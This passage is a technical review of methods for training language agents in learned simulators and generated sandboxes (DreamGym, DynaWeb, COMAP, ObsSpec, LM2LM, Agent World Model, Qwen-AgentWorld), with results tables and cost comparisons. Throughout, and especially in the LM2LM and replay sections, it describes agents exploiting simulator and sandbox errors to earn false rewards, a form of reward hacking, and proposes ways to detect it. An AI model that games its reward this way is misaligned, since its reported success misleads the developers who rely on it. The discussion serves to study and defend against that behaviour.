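Developers of language agents have seldom tried pessimism about a simulator's predictions, but many correct their simulators with real data. They vary widely in how closely they tie the simulator to the real environment. Simia, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey of text world models, is one of the loosest. It uses one language model to simulate the user, agent and environment from a handful of seed trajectories, and has produced over 90,000 transitions without using a real system. ObsSpec stays much closer to the real environment, executing every action there and using the simulator only to reduce waiting time. Methods between these extremes may use real data to correct the simulator's predictions, the policy's behaviour or the reward.

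### DreamGym: real examples for the simulator to consult

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamGym, first released in 2025. Its simulator retrieves past transitions from a buffer before each prediction.

1. Fine-tune a language model with 8 billion parameters on real transitions from public datasets. Each comes with a written explanation of why the action led to the result.
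2. Fill the buffer with real transitions.
3. At each simulated step, retrieve the stored transitions most similar to the current state and action. The simulator reads them along with the task and the history, reasons in writing, and predicts the next state and whether the task has succeeded.
4. Train the agent on the simulated rollouts with GRPO or PPO.
5. Add the simulated rollouts to the buffer, write variations of the tasks on which the agent has mixed success, and return to step 3.

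Step 5 weakens the correction. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists DreamGym among methods whose simulators evolve with the agent, but DreamGym's buffer grows with the simulator's own output. If the simulator once accepts a return after the deadline, that transition enters the buffer, and the simulator may later retrieve it as a precedent. The choice of tasks could make this worse. If an agent occasionally completes a task because of a simulator error, it has the same mixed record as it would on a moderately hard task, so DreamGym would generate more tasks like it. Chen and colleagues did not test for either effect.

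The table gives success rates after training with GRPO, averaged over three small language models. WebArena is a set of realistic tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum.

| Training | Real transitions used to train the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on logged trajectories | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Reinforcement learning in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
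| DreamGym | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| DreamGym, then the real environment | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The figure of zero excludes the real transitions used to train the simulator. Chen and colleagues tried between 2,000 and 40,000 of these, and 10,000 were enough for an agent to exceed 50 per cent on WebShop. On ALFWorld, practice in the simulator did no better than supervised training. The paper's text gives WebArena success rates above 30 per cent, but its results table has none above 14.5 per cent.

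The 5,000 transitions in the last row amount to only about 500 rollouts. They correct the policy directly, because the agent practises in the real environment. Including the PPO runs, this version beat real-environment training with 80,000 transitions in 9 of 12 comparisons on WebShop and ALFWorld. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from unlearning habits that worked only in the simulator and how much came from extra practice.

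Removing the buffer lowered success from 63.9 to 59.2 per cent on WebShop and from 13.3 to 9.7 per cent on WebArena. Consulting past transitions therefore helps, but the buffer held both real and simulated transitions, so this test does not isolate the effect of the real ones.

### DynaWeb: expert trajectories among the simulated ones

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulator fixed during agent training and uses real data to stabilize the policy. The simulator is GPT-oss-120b, an open model, fine-tuned to predict how an action changes a web page. Each page is represented as an accessibility tree, a structured text list of its visible elements. The simulator describes the change in words, then applies that description to the old page.

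The agent starts as a model with 8 billion parameters that has already imitated expert trajectories. Training then works as follows:

1. Pick a state from an expert trajectory, at any stage of the task.
2. Let the agent act in the simulator for up to five steps. A language model then judges whether the task has succeeded and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. Replace half of the simulated trajectories, chosen at random, with real expert ones.
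4. Update the agent with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that reweights whole trajectories instead of single tokens.

The expert trajectories can also reduce the effect of false rewards. Suppose the training program scores four trajectories of one task together and subtracts their average reward from each. If all four are simulated and only one receives a reward of 1, for a false success, the average is 0.25 and the false success scores +0.75. If expert trajectories with a reward of 1 replace two of the failures, the average rises to 0.75 and the false success scores only +0.25. The expert trajectories also score +0.25, so the agent partly learns by imitation, as it would with an anchor to real demonstrations. However, the update assumes that the current policy produced every trajectory, and it did not produce the expert ones.

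Ding and colleagues tested the agents on WebArena and on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. The WebVoyager results in the table are averages over the 13 sites they report.

| Agent | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, supervised training only | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| WebRL, reinforcement learning on recorded exploration | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| DynaWeb with an untrained GPT-oss-120b as simulator | 20.9% | 28.6% |
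| DynaWeb with the trained simulator | 31.0% | 35.4% |

With the untrained simulator, the agent did not improve on the live websites, even though half of its training data were real. Ding and colleagues also varied the share of real trajectories used with the trained simulator. Agents trained only on simulated trajectories did worse than the supervised baseline, but they did much better than it when about 40 per cent of the trajectories were real, and further real data added little. The comparison lacks an agent trained on the same expert trajectories with the same updates but no simulated trajectories, which would show what the simulator contributes.

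Rollouts of four to five steps worked best, and the simulator's error rates may explain why longer ones failed. The simulator matched the real change in 97 per cent of the actions that altered only part of a page. About 36 per cent of actions led to a new page, and a language-model judge found about 12 per cent of the predicted new pages completely wrong, or roughly 4 per cent of all steps. If the errors are independent, about 20 per cent of five-step rollouts and about 36 per cent of ten-step rollouts contain at least one completely wrong page.

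### WebEvolver and COMAP: the simulator changes with the agent

DynaWeb's simulator never learns from what the agent does during training. *WebEvolver* (2025) alternates between fine-tuning a web agent and fine-tuning its simulator. The simulator generates extra trajectories for the agent to imitate, much as in VLAW's loop with a robot arm, and predicts the results of candidate actions when the finished agent chooses between them. The shared training improved the agent on WebVoyager and two other sets of web tasks. Real data correct both models, but the agent can still learn errors from the simulated trajectories.

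Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COMAP*, update the simulator on fresh transitions and use it only to give the agent advice. At each step:

1. The agent drafts an action, and the simulator predicts the next state.
2. The agent reads the prediction and proposes a revised action, with a probability that revision is needed. It keeps the draft unless it is confident in the revision.
3. The environment executes the chosen action.
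4. The simulator trains on the real next state. It also trains to match a teacher, a slowly changing copy of itself that has seen the real next state.
5. The agent trains on the actions it settled on, while continuing to imitate expert demonstrations.

The teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, which gives the simulator more to learn from than a single correct text would. Training also protects the agent while the simulator is still unreliable. If the simulator and the teacher differ on what an action changes, the agent reads the real next state instead of the predicted one.

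The agent collects no reward from simulated rollouts, so it can't earn a false one. It can still learn a wrong revision from a convincing but wrong prediction, because its own judgement determines which revisions it learns from. The method's preparation uses task outcomes, although Liu and colleagues present the method as needing no external reward. They restore the environment to an earlier state, continue once from the agent's draft and once from the expert's action, and compare the results.

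They measured the simulator by how well its predicted changes overlap with the real ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Simulator's training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 32.7 |
| Supervised, on earlier data | 44.9 | 57.3 |
| On the agent's own transitions | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| COMAP, with the teacher | 85.4 | 90.3 |

Roughly four fifths of the improvement over supervised training came from using the agent's own transitions, and the rest came from the teacher. In a separate test on ALFWorld, freezing the simulator after its initial training lowered its prediction score by 26.9 per cent for the smaller model and 29.1 per cent for the larger. Liu and colleagues do not report how much freezing the simulator reduced the agent's task completion.

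COMAP's agents completed more tasks than those of *Imagine-then-Plan*, an earlier method with a fixed simulator from largely the same team. The average completion rate over four environments rose from 51.5 to 60.2 per cent for the smaller model and from 69.5 to 72.1 per cent for the larger. The larger model's gain on WebShop, 3.4 points, is about 7 tasks out of 210. The figures for how often revisions do harm are hard to trust, because revision reportedly turned 9 per cent of successful WebShop drafts into failures when only 7 per cent of successful drafts were revised.

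Even an updated simulator was most useful when predicting one step ahead. With the smaller model on ScienceWorld, Liu and colleagues let the simulator predict several steps before the agent acted, then replanned after each real action.

| Steps predicted | Accuracy, supervised simulator | Accuracy, COMAP | Success, supervised | Success, COMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4 | 86.1 | 39.4% | 51.6% |
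| 2 | 34.9 | 76.5 | 36.8% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 18.5 | 55.4 | 26.9% | 39.7% |
| 10 | 7.8 | 32.4 | 12.7% | 24.8% |

Correction roughly doubled one-step accuracy, but over ten steps the corrected simulator was less accurate than the uncorrected one was over a single step.

### ObsSpec: a simulator that can't corrupt the data

*ObsSpec* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulator to shorten training while keeping the simulator's predictions out of the training data. Its agents work in a terminal, where they spend nearly half of their time waiting for commands to run. While a command runs in the sandbox, a small language model predicts its output, and the agent starts writing its next action from that prediction. When the real output arrives, a program compares it with the prediction. If they match exactly, the agent keeps what it has written. If not, the program discards that work and the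 agent starts again from the real output.

Every rollout contains only real outputs, and a program checks the sandbox at the end to assign the reward. The agent trains on those rewards with GRPO, and the simulator trains on the real outputs from the same rollouts. A simulator error wastes time but can't earn the agent any reward.

ObsSpec's simulator has 0.6 billion parameters. Over 47,762 commands, 66.4 per cent of its predictions matched the real output exactly. A prediction took 0.1 seconds on average, while running the command took 1.7. The match rate was 97 per cent for creating a folder (which normally prints nothing), 80 per cent for printing a file, 49 per cent for running a Python program and almost zero for asking for the date. ObsSpec cut the time per rollout by 9.3 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter agent and by 14.2 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. It saved no time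 on maths problems, where the agent ran fewer commands and spent only about a fifth of its time waiting for them.

These savings are small next to DreamGym's, which removes real steps from most of the training. But the method measures the simulator's accuracy on the current agent's own actions at every step, which the looser designs do not. Montgomery and colleagues used this measure to compare a simulator frozen after 100 training steps with one that kept learning. The gap in match rate between them grew from 4.8 points at step 200 to 9.1 points at step 500. By then the updated simulator was saving about 3.9 seconds per rollout and the frozen one 1.7 seconds less, so freezing lost more than 40 per cent of the benefit.

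In these experiments, the simulator trained on saved rollouts, in their original order, after the agent had finished training. This should give the same result as training both together, because the simulator's predictions never affect the rollouts.

### WMRL and LM2LM: correcting predicted rewards

In some tasks, evaluating a result takes more computing than producing it. For example, scoring each machine-learning program that an agent writes may take hours of computing. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) therefore introduces WMRL, which trains the agent on scores predicted by a language model and rescales them at each step to match some real results.

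Suppose the model predicts scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 for three programs, and the rescaling changes these to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.65. The third program's advantage over the group's average shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07, so an overrated program has less influence on training. But the order stays the same, so the third program still gets the highest reward even if its real score is 0.4.

LM2LM, the method in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, can also correct how its simulator ranks the agent's proposals. The agent, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to how a language model is trained, such as a different optimiser. The true reward is how much the change lowers the trained model's error on held-out text. One training run can take 45 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and 25,600 runs would cost over $16 million, so a frozen GPT-6 Sol acts as the simulator and predicts each result after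 reading a list of real results. Training pauses after steps 16, 40 and 64. At each pause, researchers run some of the agent's current proposals with the highest predicted rewards and add the outcomes to the list.

The whole process used 200 real runs, half of them before training began. On held-out tasks with ordinary (autoregressive) language models, the trained agent's proposals improved results by an average of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 6.5 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. The untrained agent's proposals worsened results by an average of 7.9 thousandths.

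The choice of real runs mattered a great deal. The table compares three ways of spending the same 200.

| First 100 real runs | Other 100 real runs | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Agent's highest-rated proposals, during training | 17.1 |
| Before training | More of the researchers' prepared proposals, before training | 14.8 |
| Before training | Agent's proposals at random, during training | 10.8 |

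Random proposals from training helped less than extra data collected in advance, so fresh data from the current agent did not help by themselves. The highest-rated proposals include the overestimates that the agent is about to learn from. The figures have no error bars, so the difference between the first two rows is less certain than the difference between the first and last.

The uncorrected version is the best evidence so far that a language model in training exploits a learned simulator. At step 16, the simulator picked the better of two proposals 72 per cent of the time. By step 128, it did so only 37 per cent of the time on the proposals the agent was then making, which is worse than chance. Part of the fall came from an optimiser change to a model called NanoChat, for which the simulator predicted a gain of 0.7 to 1.25 on a normalised scale, while the real result was a loss of 1.46.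 By step 64, that change had grown from 30 to 79 per cent of the agent's NanoChat proposals. In the corrected version, its share fell to 8 per cent after the first round of real runs, and the simulator's accuracy stayed between 61 and 69 per cent.

This agent came to rely on a specific error in its simulator, as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller did. But this simulator predicts the result of a single proposal, so the case provides little evidence about errors over a long series of clicks or commands.

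### Which part each method corrects

| Method | What real data correct | Where the real data come from | Can simulator errors enter the agent's training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGym | The simulator, and the policy in an optional last phase | Logs, then about 500 new rollouts | Yes |
| DynaWeb | The policy | Expert trajectories from before training | Yes |
| WebEvolver | The simulator and the policy | New trajectories in each round | Yes |
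| COMAP | Mainly the simulator | Every real step the agent takes | Only as advice |
| ObsSpec | The simulator | Every real step the agent takes | No |
| WMRL | The size of the reward | Some executions at each training step | Yes |
| LM2LM | The size and order of the rewards | The highest-rated proposals, three times | Yes |

DynaWeb collects no real trajectories from the agent during training, and DreamGym collects none until its last phase. If the agent learns to exploit a flaw in the simulator, no real outcome will reveal this until someone tests the agent. Developers who use such a design can reduce this risk by replaying some simulated rollouts in the real environment.

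### How many rollouts to replay

If a share p of rollouts exploit the simulator, the chance that n random replays include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, 100 replays miss the exploit 37 per cent of the time and 300 miss it 5 per cent of the time.

| Share of rollouts that exploit the simulator | Chance of missing it with 100 replays | With 300 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
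| 1% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

If each replay has probability p of revealing an exploit, a 95 per cent chance of catching it takes about 3/p replays. Waiting makes an exploit easier to find, but by then the agent has already learned it. NanoChat's optimiser change appeared in 79 per cent of proposals within 64 steps.

Exploitation raises simulated reward, so replaying the highest-scoring rollouts should find it sooner than replaying random ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 rollouts exploit the simulator, and that their scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while the other rollouts' scores have mean 0 and the same spread. On average, about seven of the ten highest-scoring rollouts would then be exploits. Ten rollouts chosen at random would include at least one exploit only about 10 per cent of the time.

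The advantage is smaller when the reward is just 1 or 0, as it is for most language agents, because all successes have the same reward. Replaying only successes still helps while successes are rare. If 30 per cent of rollouts succeed in the simulator and exploits make up 3.3 per cent of those successes, 100 replays have only a 3 per cent chance of including no exploits. If 90 per cent succeed with the same number of exploits, that chance rises to 33 per cent. At that point, a developer could give priority to tasks where success has risen suddenly, or to actions that have quickly become common.

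A replay can fail even when the agent did not exploit the simulator. For example, the real shop may return different search results from the simulated one, so the recorded clicks no longer work. If 100 replayed successes include three exploits, and 10 per cent of the honest successes fail this way, there will be about ten harmless failures alongside the three exploits. The exploits should stand out because they fail for the same reason, such as the same refund call on several different orders.

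Replaying only the highest-scoring rollouts also gives a biased picture. Their real scores would usually be lower than predicted even if the policy had exploited no simulator errors, because selecting the highest of many noisy estimates favours those that are too high. These replays would also miss actions that the simulator wrongly rejects, since those earn low scores. A sample should therefore include some random rollouts. If 300 of these contain no exploit, the true share of rollouts with exploits is probably below 1 per cent.

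### Risks of correcting during training

COMAP, ObsSpec and LM2LM all found that a frozen simulator becomes less accurate as the agent changes. Updating the simulator on the current agent's rollouts can make it forget, because it sees fewer examples of whatever the agent has stopped doing. If an agent stops attempting refunds for a while, for example, it produces no refund data, and the simulator's predictions about refunds may get worse. VLAW mixed the simulator's original training data into every round for this reason. The comparisons in COMAP and ObsSpec measure accuracy on the agent's current actions, so they would not detect such a loss. LM2LM is safer here because it only adds to a list of results and never changes the simulator's weights.

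**Real data that contain only successes.** DynaWeb's real trajectories are expert demonstrations, and those with invalid actions were removed before the simulator was trained. The training data therefore included few failed clicks, and the simulator may be too optimistic, as VLAW's robot simulator was before it trained on failures. The expert trajectories used to stabilize the agent's training can't correct this, because they never show what happens after a mistake. COMAP and ObsSpec avoid the problem because their real data come from the agent and include its failures. LM2LM's results suggest that training only on successes can also harm a policy. An agent fine-tuned only on proposals that had worked averaged −23.0 on the same held-out tasks, compared with −12.2 when fine-tuned on all proposals and −7.9 without fine-tuning. However, both kinds of fine-tuning used at most 300 examples, which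 is little data to learn from.

Training the simulator and agent together can be unstable because each must adapt to changes in the other. The agent may learn from a prediction that the simulator stops making one round later, and correcting one error that the agent exploits can lead it to exploit another. LM2LM limits this by keeping the reward fixed between its three pauses. COMAP's teacher keeps 99 per cent of its old weights at each update, so their contribution halves after about 69 updates, and the agent reads real states whenever the simulator looks unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that the simulator's accuracy settled early while the agent kept improving with small fluctuations, but COMAP ran only three rounds of joint training. Longer runs would give the agent more chances to find flaws that appear after an update.

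## Do software agents need learned simulators when real sandboxes are cheap?

Correcting a simulator with fresh data during training requires access to the real software, and a developer with that access could train the agent in the software itself. Robotics developers rarely have this choice, because they can't make a thousand copies of a physical environment such as a kitchen. For software that a developer can install and reset, a sandbox is usually cheaper than a large language-model simulator, and its responses are exact. The case for simulators is stronger when a system can't be copied, its actions can't be undone, or each action takes hours.

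### Copying and resetting software

A developer can save a container with its files and database, start a thousand copies from that saved state, and delete them afterwards. An agent can close a customer's account in one copy while it refunds the same customer in another. Rollouts can also start from a state saved in the middle of a task. Code computes every next state, so a refund tool that checks the date rejects a 45-day-old order every time. The simulator error in MOPO's bound is therefore zero at every step, so there is no error for an uncertainty penalty to estimate.

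*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reinforcement learning with 1,568 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task, or about 25,000 rollouts. Some of the tasks involve office software that normally depends on outside services. For these, Xiaomi used agents to write local imitations that reproduce the software's operations, state changes and error messages. Each rollout ran in its own sandbox, free of network delays and service limits. During training, the larger model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

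### Agent World Model

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generated practice software automatically. Despite the name, their environments are ordinary programs and no model predicts the next state. For each environment, a language model works through these steps:

1. Describe an application, such as an online shop, and write ten tasks that its users might want done.
2. Design a database that supports the tasks and fill it with sample records.
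3. Write the tools that the agent can call, which read and change the database.
4. Write a check for each task that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt.

The pipeline runs each piece of code after it is written and returns any error message to the language model for another try. Wang and colleagues started with the names of 100 popular websites and produced 1,000 environments, which average 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code each.

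They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 526 of the environments. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same tasks and tools with GPT-5 simulating every tool response. They tested the agents on three tool-use benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the average score over the three model sizes.

| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
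| None | 56.7 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 as the simulator | 58.6 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Generated programs, judge reads only the trajectory | 57.6 | 24.4 | 9.3 |
| Generated programs, judge also sees the database checks | 66.9 | 31.7 | 10.1 |

The full method, in the last row, beat the simulator in all nine comparisons of model size and benchmark. More surprisingly, the third row shows that training in exact code did about as well as training in the GPT-5 simulator when a language model judged each attempt from the trajectory alone. A simulated shop has no database to inspect, so its rewards probably also came from a model reading the trajectory. The advantage of real code therefore seems to come less from exact tool responses than from more reliable rewards.

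Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 without training it to simulate tools, so the result may not apply to simulators trained on real transitions. EnvScaler, an earlier collection of 191 generated programs, gave higher τ²-Bench scores than their environments at the two model sizes for which its models were available, but lower scores on the other two benchmarks. Variety also mattered, since training on only ten environments made the smallest model much worse.

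### What a step costs

The cost of a container depends on how long it runs, including the time the agent spends thinking, while the cost of a simulator depends on how many tokens it reads and writes.

E2B's *How do I calculate the price of a sandbox?* lists hourly rates of $0.0504 per virtual processor and $0.0162 per gibibyte of memory. At those rates, the company's default sandbox, with two processors and half a gibibyte of memory, costs $0.109 an hour. Turing's *Cost model* gives a cost of about $0.00056 for a measured 36-second agent trial in a container with one processor and more memory than E2B's default.

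The table uses 0.18 cents as a rough price for a simulated step, based on the roughly $1.80 that Wang and colleagues paid GPT-5 to judge up to 1,024 trajectories. A judge reads a whole trajectory and writes a verdict, while a simulator reads the history and writes the next response, so the two calls may cost similar amounts. The table also uses four seconds for a short step, because ObsSpec's commands took 1.7 seconds on average and its agents spent nearly half their time waiting for them.

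| Type of step | Container | Time per step | Container cost per 1,000 steps | Simulator cost per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool call or command | 2 processors, 0.5 GiB | 4 seconds | $0.12 | $1.76 |
| Click in a desktop application | 4 processors, 8 GiB | 10 seconds | $0.92 | $1.76 |
| Long test suite | 2 processors, 0.5 GiB | 5 minutes | $9.08 | $1.76 |
| One-hour job | 2 processors, 0.5 GiB | 1 hour | $109 | $1.76 |

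For short tool calls, the container costs about a fifteenth as much as the simulator. With the default sandbox, the simulator becomes cheaper once a step takes more than about 58 seconds. For jobs that need a graphics processor, the threshold would be much lower.

A cheaper language model would narrow the gap. In the test set of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the simulator reads an average of 12,900 tokens per terminal step and 59,300 per tool call. To match the container at $0.12 per 1,000 steps, a terminal simulator would have to read a million tokens for about one cent, and a tool simulator for about a fifth of a cent. Reusing computation for the parts of the history that repeat would lower the cost. Very small simulators can also cost less than the container. The ObsSpec simulator took 0.1 seconds per prediction, or about $0.06 per 1,000 steps at an assumed $2 an hour for a graphics processor, but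 a third of its predictions did not match the real output.

Generated environments also cost money to build. Wang and colleagues report a cost of about $57 per 100 samples with GPT-5, so if a sample is one environment, the 526 used in training cost about $300. A run of 96 updates, with 1,024 rollouts each and 8.5 steps per rollout, takes about 836,000 steps. Running the containers for those steps would cost about $100, for a total of $400, while the simulator calls would cost about $1,470. A second training run could reuse the environments and cost only about $100.

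Neither sum matters much to a large developer. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, of which 43.8 per cent went on running the rollouts, 43.5 per cent on updating the model and 12.7 per cent on grading. The Qwen team justify their simulator by the variety and control it adds to training, and don't claim that it saves money.

### Systems that nobody can copy

*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a learned simulator as a cheaper, more controllable proxy between the agent and the real environment, not a replacement for it. The fullest argument for such a proxy is Yang's position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026). Agents already do very well in games, mathematics and competitive programming, where trying an action costs almost nothing. Yang argues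 that the remaining obstacle is the cost of acting in fields such as robotics, machine-learning engineering and laboratory science.

Slow actions also make training unstable. If an agent proposes an experiment that takes a day, the training program may update the agent many times before the result arrives. To learn from the result, the program has to weight it by the current agent's probability of making the same choice, divided by the probability when the choice was made. If each update raises that probability by a factor of 1.1, the weight is 6.7 after 20 updates and 117 after 50. Algorithms such as PPO and GRPO rely on this weight staying close to 1. Old results therefore either dominate an update or, if the program cuts off extreme weights, contribute nothing. A simulator that returns results in seconds avoids the delay.

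For ordinary software, Yang is concerned about the harm an agent could do during training, such as moving real money or exposing private data. The agent could practise in a simulated bank instead, but Yang concedes that developers without the source code can't reproduce a site's complex logic, so agents may still struggle when they move from a look-alike page to the live system. Yang also warns that agents can exploit a simulator's artefacts, and recommends regular correction with real data.

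In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for the open web, where page loading, rate limits and blocks on automated visitors slow down data collection. They trained versions of it with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 1.06 million trajectories, built largely from real sites. Some trajectories came from crawlers that clicked at random, others from agents that explored or carried out tasks. The simulator then generated 8,000 trajectories for agents to imitate. An 8-billion-parameter agent gained 9.9 points on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, and 10.9 on WebArena.

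Developers can run both benchmarks locally, since WebArena uses self-hosted sites modelled on real ones and MiniWoB++ consists mostly of small pages written for the test. The results therefore show that simulated practice transfers to other pages, but not that it was necessary. Collecting the data still required visiting live websites, though only once. Xiao and colleagues also removed steps that produced no visible change and kept only successful trajectories in the task-based part of the data. Like the Qwen team's filters, this may leave the simulator with too few examples of failure.

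Some developers have no access to the real system. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) introduced Simia for this case in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. They gave GPT-5 and o4-mini tool descriptions, the rules and one example trajectory, and the models wrote new trajectories, including the tools' responses. The team expanded about 5,000 example trajectories for customer-service tasks into 90,000.

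After training on simulated data, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters improved from 36.9 to 58.9 per cent on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-Bench, while GPT-4o scored 54.2. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.8 per cent before training, 35.7 after training on the examples alone, and 49.3 after training on the set expanded with simulated data.

Simia's reinforcement learning added less on these tasks, raising the 8-billion-parameter model from 49.3 to 51.0 per cent. A smaller model gained 7 points on office tasks that combine two or three applications. The same model, o4-mini, simulated the tools and judged whether the agent had succeeded, so it could miss errors it had made when simulating the shop. The test tasks also closely resemble the examples. The experiment shows how far an agent can get without τ²-Bench's tools, but those tools are code that anyone can run, so a developer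 who has the code would not need Simia's simulator.

### Training agents inside Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen team ran the most extensive tests of agents trained in a language-model simulator. Every test used reinforcement learning without an uncertainty penalty.

In the first, the simulator imitated OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work such as scheduling, email and file management. The simulator had never trained on OpenClaw data. The team varied the starting states and tasks of a few real trajectories to produce about 4,000 simulated environments, then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen agent in them.

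| Training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Simulator: Qwen3.6-Plus, not trained to simulate | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Simulator: Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Practicing in the simulator trained on real transitions improved the agent on both benchmarks, but practicing in a general-purpose model barely helped. This fits the weak results of the untrained GPT-5 simulator in *Agent World Model*.

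The second experiment used tool calls. Its results depended on how much the simulator knew about each task.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Ordinary simulated practice did not help on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks in 32 applications, but with control instructions the score rose by 3.7 points. On MCPMark, the gain was 12.3 points, or about 16 of the 127 tasks. Most of that gain came from database, note-taking and file tasks, and there was none on GitHub or browser automation.

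The control instructions specify errors, missing results and partial failures that the agent has to deal with, as well as the state the tools must end up in for the task to succeed. The improvement could therefore come from harder practice or from more accurate responses. The Qwen team lean towards accuracy when explaining why uncontrolled practice failed, writing that the simulator lacked the grounding to respond faithfully. An experiment that supplied the state but no artificial failures would separate the two effects.

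If the failures turn out to matter, a short program between the agent and a real tool could also produce them, for example by returning a time-out on every tenth call or passing on only the first page of results. A language-model simulator makes it easier to vary the failures, because each new one needs only a written instruction, but the program leaves the tool's other responses unchanged.

### The comparison with a live search engine

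In the third experiment, the team trained search agents in 1,000 worlds it had invented, each with a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent fictional facts, such as a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029. The simulator answered searches from these facts. The agents couldn't answer from memory, so they had to search, and they were unlikely to learn false facts about the real world.

The agents were tested on WideSearch, where an agent must fill in a table with information from the real web. The score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of required entries it finds. For individual entries, F1 rose from 34.0 to 50.3 for the 35-billion-parameter agent and from 70.1 to 74.0 for a 397-billion-parameter agent.

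The team also trained the smaller agent with a live search engine. Over the first 60 updates, the agent trained in simulation reached 50.3 and the one trained on the live engine reached 45.6. This is a rare case of training in a simulator outperforming training on the real system, but the two runs also differed in other ways.

The team had instructed the simulator to "tease information without fully answering" in its search snippets, so the agent had to open pages to find answers. Its page openings rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task, while those of the agent on the live engine fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because real snippets often contained the answer. The simulator therefore trained a skill that WideSearch rewards, while that skill declined with the live engine. The tasks must have differed too, since a real search engine can't return facts that exist only in an invented world.

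A fairer test would give both agents the same restriction. A program could shorten the live engine's snippets before the agent sees them, so that this agent would also have to open pages. If it also reached 50, the restriction would explain the gain. The published comparison supports the narrower claim that training in a well-designed practice environment, even one where every fact is invented, can work better than training in an unmodified real one.

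The Qwen team also trained an agent to predict the real environment's next response, one step at a time, and then tested it on agent tasks without further training. It improved on all seven benchmarks, for example from 33.3 to 39.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5 to 67.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. This training never rewards the agent for completing a simulated task, so the agent can't learn to rely on false successes.

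### Do real-world tests rule out exploitation?

The Qwen team argue that their tests in real environments rule out gains from exploiting the simulator. The tests do rule out one possibility, that the agent learned only the simulator's flaws, because such an agent would not complete 16 more tasks in real software.

A benchmark score combines the effects of useful skills and bad habits. If practice added 10 points through better planning and lost 4 through reliance on calls that only the simulator accepts, the score would rise by 6. A bad habit may also have no effect on the score. If an agent learned to issue refunds without checking the date, the habit would not affect its score on a benchmark with no refunds, and would appear only once a shop deployed the agent.

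Exploitation is most plausible in the uncontrolled run, because the simulator had the least information about the true state and the Tool Decathlon score fell by 0.9 points. The drop could equally be noise, or come from practice in a simulator too inaccurate to teach anything. A steep rise in simulated success while real performance stayed flat would point to exploitation.

The Qwen team were well placed to run a direct test because they built their simulated tool tasks from trajectories that frontier agents had completed in real tool environments, so many of the tasks have a real counterpart. Running the trained agent on the same tasks in the simulator and the real environment, then examining the attempts that succeeded only in the simulator, would show which simulator flaws the agent had learned to rely on. Adding an uncertainty penalty to the uncontrolled run would then test whether pessimism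 can make up for missing state.

### Agents also exploit sandboxes

Code can run exactly as written and still be wrong. GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the *Agent World Model* environments and found at least one bug in 74 per cent of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found at least one in 83 per cent. Failures to handle unusual inputs, such as missing or out-of-range values, made up 44 per cent of the bugs. A generated refund function with no date check accepts late returns every time, so a policy can learn to exploit it more easily than a simulator that accepts them occasionally.

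An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from what its training environments leave out. Wang and colleagues assumed that every user had already logged in, so their agents never practised respecting access limits, and the tasks never called for a refusal. Their 8-billion-parameter agent's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on the part of BFCLv3 that tests whether a model avoids calling tools it shouldn't, while its overall score rose.

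A bug in code is easier to deal with than a learned simulator's error, however. It has a fixed location, produces the same result on every run, and can be removed from all later training with one correction. A developer can also test the refund function with a 45-day-old order before training starts. A language-model simulator might refuse the refund in that test and grant it the next day when the request is worded differently.

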